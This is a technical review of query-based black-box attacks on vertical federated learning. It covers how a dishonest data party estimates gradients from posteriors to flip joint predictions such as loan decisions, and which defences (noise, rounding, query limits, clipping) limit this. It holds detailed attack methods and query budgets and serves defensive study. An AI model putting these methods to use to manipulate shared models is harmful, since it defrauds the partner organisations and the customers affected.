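# Defences against query-based black-box attacks on vertical federated learning, and their cost in accuracy

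## How parties share a model, and how one of them can attack it

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets organisations jointly train and use a predictive model without showing each other their data. The organisations, called parties, hold different features of the same people. For example, a bank may have records of a customer's savings and loans, while a shop has records of that customer's purchases. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes how WeBank, a Chinese bank, built risk models for its business customers with an invoice agency. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that very few VFL systems have reached real use, despite strong interest from industry, and that VFL usually involves two parties.

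Every party must contribute to every prediction, so one dishonest party can change the prediction by changing its contribution. If that party also sees the predictions, it can try small changes and learn which ones move the prediction in the direction it wants. This is a query-based black-box attack. A query is one request for a joint prediction that the attacker gets to see, and "black-box" means that the attacker uses only these predictions, without looking inside the model.

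### One loan application, step by step

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that works with a financial company to judge loan applications better. The bank has savings and loan records, and the company has records of the same people's shares and securities. Before training, the two find the customers they have in common, usually by private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the shared customers and nothing about the rest. The bank is the *active party* because it holds the labels (the right answers for past applications). The company is a *passive party* because it supplies only features. During training, the company sends in its processed features and gets back gradients, numbers it uses to adjust its own part of the model.

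After training, one prediction runs like this:

1. A customer applies for a loan, and the bank sends the customer's ID to the company.
2. Each party looks up its own features for that ID and runs its *bottom model* on them. The output is an *embedding*, a short list of numbers (16 of them in Qiu and colleagues' experiments).
3. Both parties send their embeddings to the server, which joins them end to end.
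4. The *top model* on the server turns the joined list into a *posterior*, the list of class probabilities, say 0.37 for "approve" and 0.63 for "reject".
5. The server returns the posterior to the bank, and in some systems to the company as well.

Party $i$ has features $x_i$ and a bottom model $f_i$, and computes the embedding $v_i = f_i(x_i)$. The server computes the posterior $p = f_{top}([v_1, \dots, v_N])$.

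A toy illustration, with invented numbers and a far smaller model than anyone would use, shows what the company can do with this. Let each embedding have two numbers, $(b_1, b_2)$ from the bank and $(c_1, c_2)$ from the company. The top model computes a score

$$s = b_1 + 0.8\,b_2 + 1.2\,c_1 + 0.5\,c_2$$

and approves with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a weak applicant the bank sends $(-1.5, 0.5)$ and the company honestly sends $(0.4, 0.2)$. The score is −0.52, the probability of approval 0.37, and the applicant gets no loan. If the company sends $(1.4, 0.2)$ instead, the score rises to 0.68 and the probability to 0.66, and the loan goes through. The bank's numbers are the same in both cases. With only two parties there is also no majority to appeal to: as Qiu and colleagues note, when one of the two is malicious, nobody can tell which party's features point to the right class.

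Who runs the server varies. Qiu and colleagues assign it to a neutral third party. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the active party runs the top model, which would make the bank the server. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows either arrangement.

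Horizontal federated learning does not have this problem at prediction time. Its parties hold the same features for different people. Liu and colleagues' example is Google's next-word prediction, which many phone users train jointly, each with their own data. A malicious party can still poison the shared model during training. But every party ends up with a copy of the whole model. As Pang, Yuan and colleagues point out in *ADI* (2022), an honest party can then make predictions alone, so no other party can insert a false embedding into its predictions.

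### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

In the loan example, the attacker is the financial company. It controls its own features and bottom model, and therefore its embedding. It can send any numbers it likes as the embedding, without finding a set of shareholdings that would produce them. Qiu and colleagues let the attacker write the embedding directly because continuous values are usually easier to optimise than discrete features. The company does not know the bank's features, bottom model or embedding, or the weights of the top model.

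Threat models differ most in what they let the attacker see. Qiu and colleagues test three cases:

- The attacker sees posteriors and behaves honestly throughout training.
- The attacker sees posteriors and can also identify a few training samples of the class it wants, 1 per cent of them in the experiments. That is enough for a poisoning phase, an optional step during training that makes the top model more sensitive to the attacker's embedding.
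- The attacker sees no posteriors but knows the true labels of about 1 per cent of the training samples. It trains a substitute for the top model on its own machine and prepares its embedding against that.

A financial firm could obtain labels without a break-in by asking customers about their loans under the guise of financial advice. Qiu and colleagues treat an attacker who has neither posteriors nor labels as powerless.

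An attacker that sees no answers at prediction time can still do a lot of damage. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a data supplier that follows the rules in training, infers some labels from the gradients it receives, and computes offline a fixed disturbance that it can apply to any customer. When it tampered with every sample, accuracy fell from 97.97 to 48.64 per cent on a credit-card fraud dataset and from 74.97 to 54.22 per cent on a bank-marketing dataset, which is close to random guessing for two-class tasks. The experiments gave the attacker a generous 10 per cent of the training labels, but the attack sends no queries, so a limit on queries would not affect it.

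The attacker usually wants a particular prediction, as in Qiu and colleagues' example of a party that sells loan approvals. Other attackers only want the prediction to be wrong. Pang and colleagues add a financial motive. Where parties are paid according to how much their data mattered to each prediction, a party gains by making the other parties' data irrelevant. Their attacker looks for an *adversarial dominating input*, an input from one party that determines the joint prediction almost regardless of what the others send. In their tests, an input counts as dominating if it produces the attacker's chosen label with at least 95 per cent (or, more strictly, 99 per cent) of the other party's inputs.

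The company also needs a way to get queries, because in the scheme above only the bank can start a prediction, which it does when somebody applies. In Pang and colleagues' attack, the attacker conspires with a small group of customers, who submit prepared data to the bank and tell the attacker what they submitted. Lenders often allow only one application in a given period, so Qiu and colleagues' attacker prepares its embedding in advance, on other samples, and uses it when the target application comes in. The attacker estimates which slope to follow by comparing the posteriors for slightly different embeddings (zeroth-order gradient estimation).

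### A malicious party and an intruder on the line

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, study an attacker who belongs to none of the parties but can read, replay and alter the messages between a party and the server. In the loan example, the bank and the company would both be honest, and an outsider would change the company's embedding on its way to the server. The attacker sees the posteriors because the server broadcasts them to all parties, and can query the same sample repeatedly because the system accepts a limited number of repeated requests to cope with lost transmissions. The attacker can break into only a limited number of channels at once, but can switch channels between rounds according to what worked. Each change stays within a set fraction of the embedding's range to pass a simple check on size.

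The two attacks use much the same mathematics, but their remedies differ. Encrypting and authenticating the channel should keep the intruder out, unless it has also obtained a party's keys. These measures don't stop a malicious party, which has its own valid keys and sends its false embedding through the proper channel. Defences that work on the embedding or the top model apply to both attackers, at least in principle.

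### Why a party might see the posterior at all

Zhao and colleagues reject the premise. In their account of VFL a passive party sees neither posteriors nor labels, and it may not know what the model predicts or how many classes there are. On those terms, they conclude, no existing backdoor attack on VFL is feasible. (A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger in the model during training; they count Qiu and colleagues' attack among these.)

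A passive party can still have legitimate reasons to receive posteriors, and Qiu and colleagues name two. In consulting-like arrangements, the party needs the probabilities to make its own further decisions. Posteriors are also used in data valuation, which calculates what each party's data contributed and hence what each party earns. A company that the bank pays by contribution has an interest in checking that calculation. Pang and colleagues also treat it as normal for both sides to receive the joint result.

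This looks like a disagreement about contracts more than about machine learning, and whoever runs a system can settle it for that system by checking what the server sends to whom. If the company gets nothing back, it can't carry out a query-based attack, which leaves the kind of attack that Huang and colleagues describe. Ignorance of the task seems a weaker barrier, at least for loans, because a financial company that supplies a bank with data on loan applicants can probably guess what the model is for. In the realistic attack that Zhao and colleagues outline, the attacker learns what the classes mean after deployment by sending altered embeddings and observing the responses, which requires some access to the outcome.

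Privacy is another reason to limit the release of posteriors. *PRIVEE* (2025) addresses an active party that uses posteriors and full access to the joint model to reconstruct the other parties' features.

### Why the server cannot just check the inputs

The bank can't check a suspicious applicant's embedding by recomputing it, because it would need the company's records. Data protection law restricts such transfers, and the company regards its data as an asset. If the company could hand over the records, the two would hardly need VFL. Huang and colleagues call this the "privacy-auditing contradiction", because the rule that protects suppliers' data also stops the bank from verifying their work, even when a supplier is dishonest.

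Whether the server can see the embeddings depends on the protocol. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* that the plain protocol discloses them to the server completely. In their own method, each party splits its data into shares among several servers, three in their implementation, which compute on the shares jointly, so no single server learns any intermediate value. Liu and colleagues list other techniques for hiding embeddings, including homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. These techniques protect an honest party's embedding, but they also hide a manipulated one. Jin and colleagues assume that every party follows the protocol, so their method does not address parties that lie about their input.

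Papers on defences make different assumptions about whether the defender can read embeddings. Qiu and colleagues assume that nobody can read the attacker's embedding at prediction time, which leaves only the posterior to examine. They add that a defender cannot count on a clean reference dataset, because the attacker helps to prepare the validation and test data. Zhao and colleagues assume that the active party can inspect, store and alter every embedding. A defence that screens embeddings may therefore suit one bank but be impossible for another that has bought stronger encryption.

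### Three measures

**Feature ratio** is the attacker's share of all features, in per cent. If the company holds 20 features of each customer and the bank holds 80, the company's feature ratio is 20 per cent. Qiu and colleagues vary it from 10 to 90 per cent. For images, they cut each picture in two and give the attacker one piece. Uneven splits are probably the norm. Wu and colleagues paired databases from a large public collection to represent possible VFL partners. In 66.49 per cent of the pairs, the smaller database had less than half as many columns as the larger, so the feature ratio would be below a third for the smaller partner and above two thirds for the larger. The ratio only counts features, and a single feature can matter more than a dozen others combined.

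**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attacked samples for which the model gives the result the attacker wants. Suppose the company sends manipulated embeddings for 200 applicants whom the model would otherwise reject, and the model approves 150 of them. The ASR is 75 per cent. A model's ordinary mistakes can count as successes, and ASR is hard to compare between tasks. When Zhao and colleagues ran nine attacks under a common set-up, Qiu and colleagues' attack reached 96.30 per cent on a dataset with two classes and 7.82 per cent on one with 18.

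**Main-task accuracy** is the share of ordinary, unattacked samples that the joint model classifies correctly. If the model gets 920 of 1,000 ordinary applications right, its main-task accuracy is 92 per cent. Suppose the bank installs a defence that cuts the ASR from 75 to 30 per cent, but the model now gets only 890 applications right. The defence has lowered main-task accuracy by 3 percentage points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how well the bank would do alone, which evaluations do not always report. If the bank's own model, without the company, gets 900 right, it is more accurate than the defended joint model, and the bank would do better not to collaborate.

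## How an attacker estimates gradients from queries

The gradient lists how the joint model's prediction changes with each number in the attacker's embedding. An attacker who could see inside the model would calculate the gradient directly, then shift each number in the direction that helps the attack. A party in VFL lacks the weights and embeddings for that calculation, so it estimates the gradient from queries instead.

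The attacker first turns the posterior into a single number to push down. Qiu and colleagues use the loss

$$\ell(v) = \max_{i \neq t} F(v)_i - F(v)_t$$

where $v$ is the attacker's embedding, $t$ is the class it wants, and $F(v)$ is the posterior when the other parties' embeddings stay the same. The loss is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target, and it turns negative as soon as the target wins. With two classes and a probability of approval $p$, the loss is $1-2p$, so pushing it down simply means raising $p$.

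### One coordinate at a time

Let $e_i$ be a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $h$ be a small step. For a smooth loss with slope $g_i$ along coordinate $i$, the values on either side of $v$ are

$$\ell(v \pm h e_i) = \ell(v) \pm h\,g_i + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,\ell_i'' \pm \tfrac{h^3}{6}\,\ell_i''' + \dots$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\ell(v)$ and the curvature term. Dividing by $2h$ then gives the symmetric difference:

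$$g_i \approx \frac{\ell(v + h e_i) - \ell(v - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The symmetric difference cancels the curvature term, leaving an error of about $h^2\ell_i'''/6$. A one-sided difference, which compares one shifted embedding with the unshifted one, keeps that term and has an error of about $h\,\ell_i''/2$, which is larger when $h$ is small. A full gradient for an embedding of $d$ numbers takes $2d$ queries with the symmetric difference, two per coordinate, and $d+1$ with the one-sided difference.

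In the invented loan model, the company's honest embedding was $(0.4, 0.2)$ and the probability of approval was 0.37. For the same applicant, the company now sends 0.41 and then 0.39 as its first number, and receives approval probabilities of 0.3757 and 0.3701. The difference of 0.0056 over a distance of 0.02 gives a slope of 0.28. Two more queries give a slope of 0.12 for the second number. The company can now tell which number to change and in which direction, without knowing the top model's weights of 1.2 and 0.5.

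### All coordinates at once, in random directions

The other estimator is natural evolution strategies (NES). Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* to fool image classifiers that they could only query, and Yao and colleagues use it against VFL.

NES looks at the average loss in a small cloud of points around $v$. Let $\delta$ be a random vector whose $d$ entries come from a standard normal distribution, and let $\sigma$ set the width of the cloud. The average is $J(v) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(v+\sigma\delta)]$. Write $\theta = v + \sigma\delta$ for a point in the cloud and $\pi(\theta \mid v)$ for its probability density. Since $\nabla_v \pi = \pi\,\nabla_v \log \pi$, and since $\nabla_v \log \pi = (\theta - v)/\sigma^2 = \delta/\sigma$ for a normal distribution,

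$$\nabla J(v) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\ell(v+\sigma\delta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\,\ell(v+\sigma\delta_j)$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the loss, only its values at $n$ points, and the attacker can get those from $n$ queries. Both groups draw the directions in opposite pairs, $\delta_j$ and $-\delta_j$, which turns the sum into

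$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2} \delta_j\,\frac{\ell(v+\sigma\delta_j) - \ell(v-\sigma\delta_j)}{2\sigma}$$

So each pair is a symmetric difference along a random line, and NES averages over the lines.

An NES estimate takes $n$ queries however long the embedding is, and the attacker chooses $n$. This is a big advantage for large inputs. One full gradient for a picture with 100,000 values would take 200,000 queries by symmetric differences. Ilyas and colleagues' attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks based on gradient estimation. But for an embedding of 16 numbers, symmetric differences need only 32 queries to estimate the full gradient, so NES can save few queries.

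NES also gives up accuracy to save queries. If the loss is exactly linear near $v$, the mean squared error of an estimate from $m$ pairs is $(d+1)/m$ times the squared length of the true gradient. With 16 pairs (32 queries) in 16 dimensions, the error is typically about as long as the gradient itself, whereas symmetric differences would be exact with the same number of queries. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for smooth functions in general. To match the accuracy of finite differences, random directions need a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the dimension, usually with a larger constant.

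A rough estimate may be enough for an attack. In the linear case, each pair contributes $\delta_j(\delta_j \cdot g)$, whose inner product with the true gradient $g$ is $(\delta_j \cdot g)^2$, which is never negative. A step against the estimate therefore lowers the loss, though less steeply than a step against $g$.

### The generation attack

Qiu and colleagues' generation attack uses the symmetric difference, one random coordinate at a time:

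1. The attacker collects samples that the model confidently puts in a source class, such as "reject".
2. It starts from an embedding of zeros, so that the starting point does not already belong to some class.
3. It picks one of the samples and one coordinate $i$ at random, and sends $v + he_i$ and $v - he_i$ for that sample.
4. It subtracts the estimated slope from coordinate $i$.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used up its queries, and stores the result.

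The default is 300 iterations with $h = 0.01$. Each iteration uses two queries, for a total of 600. The embedding has 16 numbers, so each number gets about 19 updates on average (300/16). Because each iteration picks a number at random, some will get a dozen updates and others 25.

The attacker prepares one embedding for a whole class of customers, because a lender's one-application rule means it must be ready in advance. Qiu and colleagues think a single embedding that flips every sample is too hard to find without true gradients and control of all the features, so they use one for each pair of source and target class. An attacker selling loan approvals needs only the embedding that turns "reject" into "approve". Turning any of ten classes into any other would take 90 embeddings, or 54,000 queries at the default budget.

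This design also lets the attacker spread the queries over many customers, because each iteration needs only two answers about the same customer and the next can use a different one. With 300 suitable customers, the attacker could in principle stay within a limit of two queries per customer. A limit of one would prevent the attacker from getting both answers, and a lender that enforced its one-application rule on every request would already have such a limit.

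A small change to a single number often hardly moves the posterior, so the estimated slope is tiny. Qiu and colleagues' attacker scales such slopes up to the order of 0.1 before using them, so the attack depends more on the sign of the slope than on its size.

### The poisoning phase

If the top model gives the attacker's embedding little weight, the attack fails even with a perfect gradient. The poisoning phase raises that weight during training. The attacker draws one random vector $r$ and adds it to its embeddings for a few training samples it knows belong to the target class, without changing any labels. Because $r$ appears only with the target class, the top model learns to associate it with that class. When the attacker later searches for an adversarial embedding, it starts from $r$ instead of zeros, in a region where the top model should respond strongly.

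In the experiments, the attacker began halfway through the ten rounds of training and altered 1 per cent of the target class, or 50 pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When the attacker held 30 per cent of the features, adding $r$ alone gave an ASR close to zero, which passed 10 per cent only when the attacker altered 9 per cent of the class. Combining this with the generation attack raised that attack's ASR from nearly 60 per cent to over 90 per cent when the attacker held half of each picture.

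The same test shows how much the gradient estimates contribute, because it includes a simpler *replay attack* that doesn't use them. The attacker uses posteriors to find samples that the model confidently puts in the target class, stores its own embeddings for those samples, and sends one of them for the target customer. On CIFAR-10 with half the features, this attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time without poisoning and 47 per cent with it, about half the generation attack's success rate in both cases.

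### How many queries the attack needs

Qiu and colleagues varied the budget from 200 to 1,200 queries, with the attacker's feature ratio at 30 per cent. One dataset, used to predict bankruptcy, contained 6,819 company records from Taiwan with 95 attributes each. On this dataset, the ASR was almost 100 per cent after 200 queries, or about six updates per coordinate, and more queries made no clear difference. On CIFAR-10, the ASR kept rising until about 1,000 queries and then levelled off.

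The paper attributes the contrast to the number of classes and to how the features are divided. A party with 30 per cent of the bankruptcy attributes has each of those attributes in full, whereas 30 per cent of a picture is only a strip of it. The paper attributes the plateau to the attacker's limited features, which more queries can't make up for.

The CIFAR-10 curve covers only attacks that turn aeroplanes into cars. At the same feature ratio, the generation attack turned 87.23 per cent of horses into deer but only 0.01 per cent into cars. To learn how many queries are dangerous, an owner would therefore have to test the particular error an attacker would want. For a two-class model on tabular data, which is what most lenders would have, the bankruptcy result is more relevant, and it suggests that a query limit would have to be well below 200 to be effective.

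Yao and colleagues' attacker uses far more queries, up to 2,000 per sample, because it computes a separate perturbation for each sample. If one NES estimate takes $n$ queries, the attacker can make at most $2000/n$ updates per sample, for instance 40 when $n = 50$. The success rate generally rose with the query budget.

The attacker must also decide which channels to break into. With seven parties and two channels attacked at a time, there are 21 possible pairs. Yao and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round, the attacker uses the results so far to draw a plausible success rate for every pair, then attacks the pair with the highest draw. It skips pairs whose best results fall short of the leading pair's average. Across six datasets, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class for 38 to 99 per cent of samples.

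### What the estimate loses against true gradients

To measure how much estimating gradients weakens the attack, Pang and colleagues searched for adversarial dominating inputs twice, once with estimated gradients (black-box) and once with true gradients from the other party's model (white-box). A real attacker would not have the true gradients.

To make the prediction insensitive to the victim's input, the attacker needs to know how the output responds when that input changes. Its accomplices therefore submit records to the bank in pairs, an original and a slightly altered copy, and the attacker takes a one-sided difference between the two results. It goes through the records in turn and adds up the changes to its own input. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 20 records were enough. Even a small set of records can still require many queries, because the algorithm queries the joint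 model again whenever the attacker's own input changes.

The table gives the success rate at the 95 per cent threshold, which is the percentage of the attacker's test inputs that it could turn into dominating inputs. This is a stricter measure than ASR. In the "free" columns, the attacker may change its input at will. In the "bounded" columns, each feature must stay within its normal variance, which makes the input harder to spot.

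| Dataset | Free, true gradients | Free, estimated | Bounded, true gradients | Bounded, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit-card default | 99.8 | 99.0 | 87.6 | 54.1 |
| Vehicle shapes | 98.4 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| MNIST digits | 92.9 | 78.8 | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| NUS-WIDE (images and text) | 65.1 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 40.0 |

Using estimated gradients instead of true ones lowers the attacker's success rate by less than 8 percentage points in seven of the ten comparisons. The large losses are on NUS-WIDE and MNIST with free changes and on the credit data with bounded ones. Estimated gradients did better in one case, NUS-WIDE with bounded changes under the stricter 99 per cent threshold, where the success rate was 32.8 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for true gradients. Pang and colleagues suggest that the estimated gradients were somewhat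 too large, which sped up the search.

The figures for the credit dataset overstate the attack's effect, because 25 per cent of the attacker's unaltered inputs already dominated the prediction at the 95 per cent threshold. On the other four datasets in the table, the share was below 3 per cent.

Keeping accomplices out would weaken the attack on some datasets but not all. When the attacker knew only the range of each feature in the victim's data and used 20 random inputs, its success rate with bounded changes fell from 40.0 to 14.9 per cent on NUS-WIDE and from 33.9 to 15.5 per cent on MNIST. On the credit data it barely changed, from 54.1 to 54.0 per cent.

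### Where a defender can interfere

The symmetric difference estimates a gradient by dividing a small change in the model's output by the small change in the input that produced it. A defender can shrink the output change, mask it with noise, round it away, or limit the number of queries. The defender can also limit how much an accurate gradient helps the attacker.

When the attacker moves one number by $h$ in each direction, the two resulting losses differ by about $2h\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that number. A server can shrink this difference by transforming the embeddings before they reach the top model. But an attacker that scales up small slopes is unaffected if every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the transformation must also either push the differences below the noise or rounding error, or change the direction of the gradient.

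Noise has a larger effect than its size suggests. Suppose that the server adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each answer. The two errors, $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$, enter the estimate as $(\varepsilon_+ - \varepsilon_-)/2h$. The variance of their difference is $2s^2$, so the standard deviation of the error in the slope is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{2h} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,h} \approx \frac{s}{1.41\,h}$$

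With $h = 0.01$, the division multiplies the noise by 71. Noise of 0.01 in each probability, which a bank would hardly notice, becomes an error of 0.71 in the estimated slope. The true slope of the approval probability in the invented loan model was 0.28, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 35 per cent of the time.

The attacker's simplest response to the noise is to use a larger step. With $h = 0.1$ the error drops to 0.07, while the curvature of this toy model adds less than 0.001. Berahas and colleagues' error bound for symmetric differences has the same two parts, one that grows with $h^2$ and one that grows with the noise divided by $h$, so the best step grows with the cube root of the noise. So noise that defeats an attacker with a fixed step of 0.01 may do little against one that adjusts its step. With NES, the noise in each coordinate is also $s/(1.41h)$ if the attacker uses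 as many queries as a full set of symmetric differences and random steps of the same typical length. The attacker can also average over repeated queries, which *PRIVEE* found reduces noise in confidence scores.

Rounding works in a similar way and has a similar weakness. If the bank in the toy example returns two decimals, the company sees 0.38 and 0.37 and estimates a slope of 0.5 instead of the true 0.28. With one decimal, both answers are 0.4 and the estimated slope is zero. But if the company uses a larger step of 0.5, the one-decimal answers are 0.5 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.3, very close to the true value. A check on the size of embeddings would limit such steps, so the two defences should be used together.

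Withholding the probabilities altogether is a more drastic defence. Ilyas and colleagues' attack on a large image classifier took a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all the probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. Even with only the label, the attack succeeded on 90 per cent of images. Returning only the top class and its probability gives no extra protection to a lender whose model has two classes, because one probability determines the other.

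The fourth point is the number of queries, and the effect of a limit depends on how the defender counts them. A limit per customer restrains an attacker who works on one sample at a time, but restraining the generation attack requires a limit on the party's total queries. Some attackers barely depend on these points. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the data supplier calculates gradients on its own substitute top model. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers access to posteriors unrealistic and presents an attack that collects only predicted labels.

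All of these attackers are limited by how much they can influence the prediction, which also depends on the other parties' embeddings. Suppose, in the toy model, that the server clips each number in an embedding to between −1 and 1. The company can then add at most 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 to the score. If the bank's numbers contribute less than −1.7, the model rejects the applicant whatever the company sends, even if the company knows every slope exactly.

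## How protection depends on the attacker's share of the features

A party with 10 per cent of the features usually has less influence on the prediction than a party with 60 per cent, so a defence that works against the smaller party may fail against the larger one. Before choosing a defence, the bank in the loan example needs to know how far the company could move the prediction without one.

### Attack success without a defence

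Qiu and colleagues ran the generation attack on undefended two-party models, with the attacker holding from 10 to 90 per cent of the features. The attacker saw posteriors and behaved honestly during training. On three two-class datasets (the Taiwanese bankruptcy records, Criteo's ad-click records and IMDB's film reviews), the ASR was nearly 99 per cent once the attacker held more than 30 per cent of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes, the attacker needed more than half of each picture to succeed often. On FER, a set of facial-expression pictures, the ASR reached 99 per cent only when the attacker held 90 per cent of each picture.

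The poisoning phase lowers these thresholds. With it, an attacker holding 30 per cent of each MNIST digit had an ASR of 85 per cent, and one holding 10 per cent of the bankruptcy attributes had over 99 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives close to 90 per cent for a two-class model with 10 per cent of the features, without naming the dataset.) Even the attacker without posteriors, who uses a substitute model, did well with more than 50 per cent of the features, or more than 30 per cent in two-class tasks. A lender with a two-class model therefore can't assume that a supplier of only a tenth of the features is harmless.

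Qiu and colleagues again point to the split, which leaves the attacker with only a strip of each picture. This is a conjecture, and it fits the film reviews badly. The attacker held only some of the words in each review, yet succeeded as often as with tabular data. (Qiu and colleagues reply that a single word may decide a review's class.) The number of classes explains the results at least as well, since all three easy datasets have only two. The results on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 classes, also fit this explanation, as all the attacks weakened there at feature ratios below 70 per cent, even with the poisoning phase.

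For the facial expressions, Qiu and colleagues blame the model's low accuracy, which was around 60 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The explanation, also a conjecture, is that a model that often misclassifies genuine features may misclassify the attacker's as well.

Like the query counts, the CIFAR-10 curve covers only attacks that turn aeroplanes into cars, an error that is easier to cause than most. Qiu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of classes at a feature ratio of 30 per cent. Turning aeroplanes into cars worked 57 per cent of the time, but the average across all pairs was 21 per cent, and only 13 pairs exceeded 50 per cent. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has an easier task, because an embedding meant to turn dogs into cats may turn some of them into deer instead, which also counts as a success.

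### A linear illustration of the threshold

An invented linear model shows why the attacker needs a minimum share and what moves that minimum. Suppose that every party's honest features support the correct answer with a strength of 0.4. The top model averages the contributions, giving the attacker a weight of $s$ and the other parties together a weight of $1-s$. When everyone is honest, the score is 0.4, and the prediction is correct as long as the score stays above zero. The attacker now replaces its contribution with $-c$, the most misleading value that the server will accept. The prediction flips when

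$$0.4\,(1-s) - c\,s < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{0.4}{0.4+c}$$

| Largest misleading contribution $c$ | Weight the attacker needs |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 9% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% |

A limit on the size of embeddings reduces $c$, which raises the weight that the attacker needs, but an attacker with enough weight still succeeds at any $c$ above zero. Once the attacker's weight passes 50 per cent, the limit also starts to reduce accuracy. To stop a party with a weight of 70 per cent, the server would have to hold $c$ below 0.17, which is less than half the strength of an honest contribution, so it would discard much of what its largest supplier contributes. This analysis is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' test of normalisation, in which the attacks weakened at small feature ratios but kept their strength above 50 per cent.

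Customers also differ in their margins. With $c = 1$ and a weight of 30 per cent, the attacker can flip the prediction for every customer whose margin among the honest parties is below $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$, so the ASR is the share of customers below that threshold. The attacker needs a weight of only 9 per cent to flip the prediction for a customer with a margin of 0.1.

### Why counting features is not enough

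The $s$ in this model is a weight, and a party's weight need not match its share of the features. Qiu and colleagues use the feature ratio as a stand-in for importance, citing work on data valuation that found contributions proportional to the number of features. One of their own experiments shows where the stand-in fails. It uses records of 20,000 Android apps in two classes. One party holds a table of each app's characteristics, such as the number of permissions it requests, and the other holds the app's written description. The table matters much more for the classification. Qiu and colleagues attacked from each side in turn, with the poisoning phase switched on:

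| Attack | ASR from the table (%) | ASR from the description (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the poisoning vector alone | 0.93 | 15.02 |
| Enlarging an embedding from the target class | 100 | 11.23 |
| Replay attack | 100 | 22.05 |
| Generation attack | 100 | 100 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the importance of the attacker's features determines the power of the attack. That holds for the enlarged embedding and the replay attack, but not for the generation attack, which succeeded every time even when the attacker held the less important features. A party whose honest data hardly matter can still do great damage by optimising its embedding, at least if it could also poison the training.

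Yao and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, among seven parties, each with four of the 28 columns of pixels. The intruder searched for the best pair of channels and settled on parties 1 and 7, presumably the left and right edges of the picture, which often show little of the garment. Because all seven parties had the same number of features, the feature ratio could not have predicted which pair was the most dangerous.

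To measure influence directly, Pang and colleagues varied the split of each picture between two parties and counted how many of a party's unaltered inputs dominated the prediction at the 95 per cent threshold.

| Party's share of the features | MNIST: dominating inputs (%) | MNIST: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: dominating inputs (%) | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29% | 0.00 | 97.55 | 0.00 | 86.56 |
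| 39% | 0.00 | 97.81 | 0.30 | 86.34 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 97.78 | 2.63 | 86.55 |
| 57% | 5.79 | 98.01 | 13.9 | 86.22 |
| 64% | 50.40 | 98.20 | 31.3 | 86.21 |
| 68% | 72.40 | 97.62 | 36.2 | 86.38 |

On MNIST, raising the attacker's share of the features from 50 to 64 per cent raised the proportion of dominating inputs from below 1 to over 50 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, so an owner who watches only accuracy would not notice how much control one party had gained over the predictions. The deliberate attack also became easier, and its success rate was close to 100 per cent once the attacker held more than 64 per cent of each MNIST digit or more than half of each CIFAR-10 picture.

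Pang and colleagues attribute this to the models' weights, which were roughly the same size for every feature. A party with more features therefore has more total weight and can move the output further with the same amount of tampering. They recommend that parties hold similar numbers of features. An even split prevents accidental domination but offers little protection against an attack. With 50 per cent of the features, their black-box attacker could still turn more than 90 per cent of its CIFAR-10 inputs into dominating ones. A bank also has limited control over the split, because it can leave out some of the company's features but can't invent more of its own.

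### Estimating exposure before choosing a defence

Whoever runs the server can estimate a party's influence in three steps, provided that the protocol lets it read the embeddings:

1. Hold one of the company's honest embeddings fixed, combine it with the bank's embeddings for a few hundred other customers, and count how often the prediction stays the same. Repeat this for many of the company's embeddings. This is Pang and colleagues' measure of domination, and it needs no attack.
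2. Optimise the company's embedding for the error that would pay, such as turning "reject" into "approve". The server has the top model, so it can use true gradients instead of queries. Run the test at several limits on the size of the embedding.
3. Retrain the model with the poisoning phase and repeat the second step. The Android result suggests that a test without poisoning could underestimate a party with unimportant data.

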